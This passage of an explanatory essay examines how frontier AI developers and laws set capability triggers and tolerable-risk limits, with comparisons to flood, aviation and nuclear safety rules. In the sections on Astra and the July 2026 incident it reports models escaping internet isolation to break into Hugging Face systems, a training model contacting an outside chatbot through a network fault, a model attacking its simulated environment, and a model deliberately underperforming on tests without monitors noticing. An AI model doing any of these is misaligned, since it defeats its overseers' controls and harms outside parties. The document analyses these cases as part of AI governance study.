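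At the other extreme, a trigger can take effect only after an outcome has occurred. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes such a trigger for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to progress as much in one year as it previously would have in two, with automation as a plausible cause. OpenAI has a similar trigger, which it calls a "lagging indicator" because the acceleration must already have happened. For a biological weapon, the outcome would be an attack, so a company needs a trigger that takes effect when a model becomes able to help with one.

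### Wording a biological trigger

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two levels for biological and chemical weapons:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First level | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Second level | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop new weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
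| Basis for comparison | Tools available in 2021 | For the second level, the best AI models of 2023 |

Both companies define the people their capability triggers refer to. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Anthropic's well-funded team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The experts the model would replace number perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

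OpenAI compares each new model with the tools of 2021 so that small increases in help add up. If it compared each model with the previous one, a series of models could each add a little help without any of them reaching the trigger.

Other parts of the wording are much less exact. Neither company gives a figure for how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant", so two experts who agree about everything a model can do might still disagree about whether it has reached one of these triggers, whereas a dike inspector can measure a crest height.

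### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information for five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Because an attacker might get around the model's refusals, the testers use a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and tools they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a way to make the same model perform better.

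The step from test scores to real help is difficult. Suppose that half of all novices would get through each of the five stages on their own, and that a model raises this to 70%. If the stages are independent, the share of novices who complete all five rises from

0.5⁵ = 0.031 to 0.7⁵ = 0.168,

or from about 3% to 17%. A moderate improvement at each stage becomes a fivefold improvement overall. But if one stage remains almost impossible, help with the other four hardly matters.

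OpenAI therefore uses two kinds of evidence. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the trigger. If the results are unclear, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

The tests have become more specialised as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, lists tests of general knowledge about biological risks and of troubleshooting in virology. It also lists tests of how well the model predicts the behaviour of proteins and virus shells, which is closer to an expert's work than a novice's.

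At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff. The group can decide whether the model has reached the trigger, or ask for deeper investigation. It considers all the available evidence, so a high score does not automatically mean the model has reached the trigger. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

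At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

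### Safeguards and release

When a model reaches OpenAI's High capability level, the company must protect it against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. Staff describe these safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways someone could cause severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. Staff can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

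The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stricter conditions, such as limiting access to a smaller group of users. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it has no plan to release the model.

Anthropic responds to its first level with ASL-3 protections. These include security measures and classifiers, which are programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. They also include exemptions for trusted users and payments to people who find ways around the classifiers. For the second level, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use.

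Anthropic also recommends standards for the whole industry. At the first level, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it. At the second level, the argument should also cover well-resourced attackers, which would probably require much tighter security. Anthropic expects to meet the first standard but does not say that it expects to meet the second.

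Both companies therefore have to judge how much risk is tolerable once a model reaches a trigger capability, but neither gives a number for the tolerable level.

OpenAI assesses every frontier model that it plans to release, while Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic must have an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model that has reached the trigger for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A model that has reached only the biological triggers does not require an outside review, although the Trust can ask for one.

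### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its triggers "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to a risk estimate than OpenAI's wording, because expected harm depends on how many people would try and how many would succeed. Google also sets alert thresholds below these levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

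Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes. Its staff described scenarios that could lead to each outcome, then asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. If so, and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development. The word "uniquely" made this trigger hard to reach, because a model that made an attack far easier might not meet it if a determined group could have carried out the attack without the model.

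The framework that xAI published in August 2025 was more numerical. It allowed the company to release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This is a fixed standard for a test result, and anyone with the questions could check it. It is not a limit on risk. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, a user who tried 20 versions of a question would have a chance of

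1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

of getting at least one answer. Attempts by the same person are not really independent, but the calculation shows why a low failure rate on single questions gives limited protection against a persistent user.

The companies' relative positions have since changed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades safety practices more broadly, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, but OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran more kinds of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

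### Laws in Europe, California and New York

None of the three main laws on frontier AI contains a capability trigger of its own or a number for tolerable risk. They set a compute threshold and leave the rest to the developers:

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
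| Capability triggers | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own |
| Number for tolerable risk | None; developer sets its own criteria | None | None |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific of these texts about triggers. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also consider how the model tends to behave or a risk estimate. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must then explain which risks it would accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

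Requiring a tier that the model has not reached is useful because it makes the developer plan for abilities that its models do not yet have. But two signatories can comply with quite different tiers and criteria. The limits in Dutch flood law also vary from place to place, but parliament sets them, and a dike manager cannot choose a more lenient one.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as TensorFeed reports. They must publish a framework and explain how they use thresholds to identify dangerous abilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm.

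OpenAI's own framework uses a much higher threshold: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover the risks defined in the Californian and European laws. Anthropic also deals with the legal definitions separately from its main policy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), points out that a Californian developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write that they "may consider" pausing development instead of promising to pause, since carrying on would hardly breach the weaker wording.

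New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the act in December 2025, the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. OpenAI now wants a national law as well, and says it should be mandatory and based on capabilities.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

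The best argument for capability triggers is that developers can use them now. A company can test a model's knowledge of virology long before anyone can estimate how many terrorists would use the model. A trigger also gives staff a reason to prepare, because they know which safeguards the next model may need.

Companies have acted on their triggers without proof that a model had reached them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice. In December, OpenAI reported that it was planning as though new models could reach the High level, with a focus on cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025).

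Requiring developers to add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model is dangerous puts the burden of uncertainty on them. It also gives them a reason to improve their tests, because weak tests cost them money. If safeguards were required only after a model was proven dangerous, developers would benefit from weak tests.

The most demanding case so far concerned cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework puts a model at the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company judged that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development.

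ExploitBench, a standard test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, was no longer much help. Astra scored 100% on it, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While solving it, Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

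The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July. It wrote stricter rules for isolating and monitoring its models, continued smaller experiments under them, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company first judged that the model might be Critical.

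The trigger delayed Astra and led OpenAI to initially give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have stopped some of the remaining 8.5%. But the announcement gave no minimum refusal rate for release, and the 2025 framework contained no finished standard for Critical models. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not announce the revision until August, when Astra may already have reached it. The company therefore wrote the standard and judged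 its own compliance within a few weeks, while the product was waiting to be released.

### A break-in below the Critical level

The incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. During an internal test of cyber abilities, an OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, not Critical.

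OpenAI's rules for models at the High level in cybersecurity focused on public release and large-scale use by staff. Neither applied to this model. OpenAI's chief scientist explained in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on a capability estimate can fail if the estimate is wrong.

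OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been on those public products. A capability trigger does not account for such differences in conditions of use unless the company also writes rules for each setting. OpenAI's framework did call for a new assessment if conditions changed significantly, for example if the company let outsiders retrain a model, but this provision did not protect the test environment.

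A model's behaviour can also matter more than its capability level. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra was the more capable attacker. On this evidence, Astra was less likely to repeat the July incident.

But Astra was also harder to monitor. When OpenAI pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Test scores may therefore fail to show that a model has reached a trigger. The 2025 framework had already proposed using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if testers could not overcome this problem.

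### From triggers to safety cases

Under a trigger, training continues until a test gives a reason for concern. After the incident, OpenAI began to favor making the argument for safety first. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Ideally these documents would be *safety cases*, evidence-backed arguments that the risk is acceptable, like those that dam agencies write. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that such arguments could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

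OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the handling of a model into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. 日本時事新聞 lists the main protections at each stage:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own good behaviour, classifiers, monitoring |
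| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own good behaviour, classifiers, investigations afterwards |

For biological weapons, this means that the classifiers that block dangerous help apply to staff in the same form as to the public, from the time staff start using a model for everyday work. OpenAI still limits access to its most capable life-sciences model to researchers it has vetted. If the evidence falls short at any stage, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

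Some of the new rules are fixed standards. Frontier training must have no connection to the internet, and a central system must be able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. An incident on 20 September gave OpenAI a reason for the second rule. A model in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the work. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

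The safety reviews still depend on people inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on extreme risks, and divided its tasks among other departments. Specialists who work closer to the engineers may have more influence on a model's design, but this arrangement leaves no single team whose main job is to object.

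### Rewriting the triggers

Companies can also change the triggers. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense while the technology changes this fast, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to know how much they can rely on a company's commitments.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar plans among the common features of company frameworks.

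In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with its separate lists of company plans and recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise applies only to models that reach, or are about to reach, the trigger for automated AI research, so it would not cover a model just because it could help design a new biological weapon.

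Although the new version of the policy binds Anthropic less, it requires the company to explain more. Anthropic must now publish an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

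OpenAI's 2025 revision was similarly mixed. The company introduced Safeguards Reports and explicit criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, but it stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the damage one decision can do, but a fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 loses some of its value if OpenAI can weaken the required safeguards because a competitor's are weaker.

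Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no tolerance defines acceptable risk through whatever safeguards it chooses, and nobody can easily see when the standard weakens. For example, readers of Anthropic's revision can see that the company dropped its promise to pause, but not how much more risk it would now accept.

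The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do, so a company with a vague framework may be careful in practice. The scoring also involves judgement, and the results predate the 2026 revisions. The scores are still relevant to the laws, which rely on these frameworks to hold developers to account.

Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has reached a trigger, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks developers to argue that their models are safe, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. It concludes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

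## Writing tolerable-risk numbers for frontier AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks of a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could express them as capabilities or as estimates of risk, and they mostly chose capabilities. Several groups of researchers have since argued that developers or regulators should also write down a risk target. Their proposals either leave the number blank or fill it in only as an illustration, so they differ mainly in how they would use the target.

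### Proposals with blanks

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests limits of this form: the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The paper does not give values for X and Y. After choosing them, a regulator or company would build a risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the target unless the developer added safeguards. Developers would base most decisions on this level, the capability trigger, because they can test a capability more reliably than they can estimate a risk.

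The Dutch government derived its flood probabilities from tolerable individual risk in a similar way, but Koessler and colleagues want the target only to inform the trigger. A company could keep a trigger that looks too lenient if the capability is very useful or the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. If the estimate for a particular model exceeded the target, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator.

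The organisation SaferAI has proposed a stricter version in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Each developer would commit to a risk tolerance, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year, and turn it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards must work. If the safeguards fell short, development would stop until they improved. Stelling and colleagues drew on this framework when they scored company policies.

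Suppose that a model with a certain test score would, without safeguards, add 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack, and that the tolerable addition is 1 in 10,000. The safeguards must then stop 99% of such attacks. If the best available safeguards stop only 90%, the added risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerable level. The developer then has to make the model less capable, or someone has to accept the higher risk. Campos and colleagues expect developers to adjust mainly the model's capability, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

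*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and attaching safeguards to each tier. Developers would classify a system before training, during it and after release, and again if the threat changed, for example if a skilled new terrorist group appeared. Where nobody can estimate probabilities, the tiers would be based on scenarios, or on capabilities if scenarios can't be used either.

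| Proposal | Form of the limit | Numbers given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koessler and colleagues | The chance of X damage rises by at most Y percentage points | None for the limit |
| Campos and colleagues | Less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year | Illustrations: 10% a year for damage to critical infrastructure, 1% a year for $500 million in losses |
| Caputo and colleagues | An X% chance of Y harm, for each tier | Illustration: a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable, 5% is not |

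The illustrations are not recommendations. A 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure would mean about one such event per decade, and Campos and colleagues call their 1% example fictional.

Other researchers have recommended actual numbers, but for a different quantity. One suggested threshold treats a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points or more at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Testers could estimate this by comparing teams that have the model with teams that have only the internet. But this is a capability trigger with a number in it, since it leaves out how often anyone tries. If a model raises a group's chance of completing an attack from 5% to 30%, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that such a group makes an attempt, the added risk is

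0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025 a year, or 1 in 4,000.

If one group tries every year, the added risk is 1 in 4. The same threshold can therefore correspond to very different risks.

### Added to what?

Criminals and terrorists can attack without AI, so whoever sets a target has to specify whether it limits the total risk or only the part that AI adds, which researchers call *marginal risk*. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to use the added risk where the danger already exists. They would measure it in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths for a common danger, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. The added risk equals the total risk for dangers that only AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control.

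The risk a model adds depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, one with the models already on sale, or one with only competitors' models. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 10 in 10,000 before AI, and ten developers in turn release models that each add 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 2 in 10,000 above the risk at the time of each release, all ten models pass, and the chance of an attack doubles. If the limit is instead 2 in 10,000 above the risk before AI, the third model fails, although it adds no more risk than the first.

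If two models would help an attacker equally well, withdrawing only one does not reduce the risk, because the attacker can use the other. Lawyers often ask whether harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's action, and by that test neither developer has added any risk. A baseline fixed in time, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this result, but it counts help that attackers can already get elsewhere as risk added by a new model.

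A developer could even count the models it expects from its rivals in its baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so. A fixed baseline is safer for the public, though it is sometimes unfair to the latest developer.

### One model or the whole industry

The public is exposed to all the developers at once, as Caputo and colleagues point out, while most discussion of risk management concerns a single company. If the tolerable risk from the whole industry is 1 in 10,000 a year, and ten developers each release four models a year, equal shares allow each release to add

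0.0001 / 40 = 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000.

Dutch engineers divide a flood probability among causes of failure in much the same way, but they know the length of the dike, whereas new AI developers can appear at any time. Each new developer would reduce the others' shares. Equal shares per developer would also give companies an incentive to split in two, as per-site limits did for chemical plants.

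Campos and colleagues describe how a company could divide its permitted risk among different dangers. A developer that wants a model to be good at programming could accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers. The developer chooses the division, but somebody still has to set each company's total.

The number also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, each set at 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but only slightly higher than their total of 90 in a million.

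### A year, a release or an hour of use

Aviation regulators count risk per flight hour, and nuclear regulators count it per year of a reactor's operation. A limit per hour of use permits more accidents as use grows, which would matter for a technology with more than a billion users. A limit per release likewise permits more accidents as the number of releases grows. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per release, a company that released 20 models in a year would add a total risk of about 1 in 500.

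A yearly limit avoids both problems, but someone has to decide which year's harm counts. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would suit business planning, but that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a calculation covering only the first year would miss the resulting harm. This matters most for models whose weights, the numbers that define a trained model, are public, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot withdraw the model when the danger becomes clear.

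### Deaths, money and individuals

A common unit would let a regulator compare different dangers and spend safety money where it does the most good. The obvious unit is deaths for biological weapons and money for cyberattacks. A rule that uses both, as California's SB 53 does with its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, implicitly sets an exchange rate between them. At the 6.7 million euros per death that Dutch flood planners used, 50 deaths amount to 335 million euros, well under half of the law's limit for damage. The two limits don't have to match, but a developer trying to minimise total harm would need to know whether the difference was intended.

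A limit on individual risk, which does much of the work in Dutch flood and chemical policy, would do very little here. People near a plant bear most of its risk, while an AI-assisted attack could happen almost anywhere. Suppose that AI adds a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that everyone in the world is equally exposed. The individual risk is

0.01 × 1,000 / 8 billion = 0.00000000125 a year, or 1 in 800 million.

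This is 800 times lower than the Dutch limit for chemical plants, even though an attack of this size would happen about once a century. A rule for AI therefore needs a limit on societal risk, such as a line on an FN curve. Otherwise, developers could comply while creating a very large danger, as long as it was spread over a very large population.

### Counting the benefits

A stricter target may also keep useful models off the market. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when setting the target, which could allow more risk if the benefits were greater. Because the target would already account for benefits, companies could not argue case by case that a profitable model deserved an exception.

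One method comes from shipping, where regulators estimated how much benefit airlines provide for each death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries. Caputo and colleagues add that nobody can say in advance how likely a particular model is to help cure a cancer. They want benefits to count eventually, but would base the tiers on harm alone until people can measure both.

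Even a good estimate would not settle who should receive the benefits. While a person living below a dam may get water or electricity from it, a person who never uses AI can still die in an attack that AI made easier. A net benefit to society therefore does not by itself justify the risk to that person.

### What aviation's one in a billion covers

Campos and colleagues point to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. For one aircraft flying continuously, that limit is one failure in about 114,000 years.

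The number applies only to failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, such as the loss of all flight controls, and it applies to each failure separately. An aircraft with a hundred possible failures of this kind, each just within the limit, could have one every 10 million flight hours. The number does not cap the total crash rate from all causes, and it excludes sabotage. It comes from a 1988 advisory circular, which is guidance for manufacturers on meeting a binding certification rule.

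No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A developer cannot simply multiply the failure rates of an AI model's safeguards in this way, because a person who wants to misuse the model looks for a way past all of them at once. The aviation number is therefore a poor model for misuse, which is the danger most companies first wrote triggers for. It might better suit a few narrower requirements, such as the reliability of equipment that shuts down a model.

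### What the nuclear safety goals cover

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its safety goals for trial use in 1983 and adopted them as policy in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer in the surrounding population. According to Koessler and colleagues, the 1983 text applied the first limit to individuals within one mile of a plant and the second to the population within 50 miles.

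The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether to propose new general requirements or order improvements at existing plants. Operators don't have to prove that each plant meets the goals, and mostly deal with the requirements that result from them. Koessler and colleagues have this example in mind when they suggest that risk targets should shape capability triggers.

The NRC's new licensing rules, Part 53, give risk estimates a larger role. The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear* explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. It adds that risk analysis, which mostly complemented the older rules, now also determines how applicants plan for emergencies. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the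 NRC changed its draft provision on health objectives before issuing the final rule.

Part 53 also keeps a fixed standard. In an accident that a plant must be designed to withstand, a person at the edge of the surrounding exclusion area may receive a radiation dose of at most 25 rem in two hours (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026)). The risk measures apply to other events. An applicant that chooses its own risk target is like a developer setting its own criteria for acceptable risk under the EU's AI code. The important difference is that the applicant needs a licence from the NRC before it can operate a reactor.

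Another change affects the duty to reduce risk further once a limit is met. For 50 years, American users of radioactive materials have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty similar to the British ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits". *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the maximum doses. Facilities would instead have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the maximum. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA, and the NRC expected to finish its rule within months. In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the change as still in preparation.

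The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change removes ambiguity and does not lower the standard. That is true of the maximum dose, but a facility far below the maximum would have less reason to reduce exposure further. Anyone who cites American nuclear regulation as a precedent for AI should specify which part they mean, because the NRC may soon keep the dose limits but drop the duty to reduce exposure below them.

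### Copying a number from another industry

Regulators have often copied one another's numbers, which is partly why a limit of 1 in a million a year for individual risk is so common. They agree much less about large accidents. In a comparison cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator looking for a number to copy could therefore find a precedent for almost any level of strictness within this 100,000-fold range.

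### Who may set the number

None of the three proposals would let AI companies set the tolerable level of risk permanently. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want developers to publish their own number, consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. Caputo and colleagues also want the public and governments to decide. Companies know their models best, but they benefit from a lenient number while others bear much of the harm.

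Caputo and colleagues suggest finding out how much risk the public would accept by surveying the people exposed or by studying the risks people already take. Studying existing risks, such as driving, works badly for AI, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while many people exposed to AI risk have neither chosen it nor benefited from it. Surveys are difficult because people may judge small probabilities inconsistently. Someone might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year but refuse a 1 in 100 chance over a century, although the two are almost the same.

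A survey of opinions about regulation is not a substitute for asking how much risk the public would tolerate. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), for example, looked at which thresholds would suit advanced AI and described it as unclear which specific ones would be appropriate. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still listed setting criteria and accepting risk among the field's unresolved topics.

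Governments have not agreed on a number either. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is a good reason for a common limit, but the signatories did not adopt one. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA objected that the agreement was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict limit would have left out much of the industry.

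### False precision

Critics object that a target such as 1 in 10,000 implies knowledge that nobody has. Frontier AI has caused few disasters from which to estimate a rate, and experts may disagree by a large factor about how likely one is. A company could also choose the estimate that lets it release its model.

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* replies that capability triggers already contain an unstated tolerance for risk. It describes a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person fears an attack that could kill more than a million people, and the other puts the chance at 5% and finds that acceptable. At that probability, the second person is accepting at least 50,000 expected deaths. Without the number, the two might have kept arguing about test scores when they actually disagreed about how much risk to take. SaferAI adds that the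 first risk estimates for nuclear reactors were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism and led to better estimates and safer plants.

This is a strong argument for writing the number down, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether a company may release a model, because a poor estimate can improve a discussion without being good enough to settle it. Koessler and colleagues accept this, so for now they want risk targets only to inform decisions. To make manipulation harder, they suggest that a regulator could require outside assessors, or have a different person estimate each step of an attack so that no assessor could easily steer the final result.

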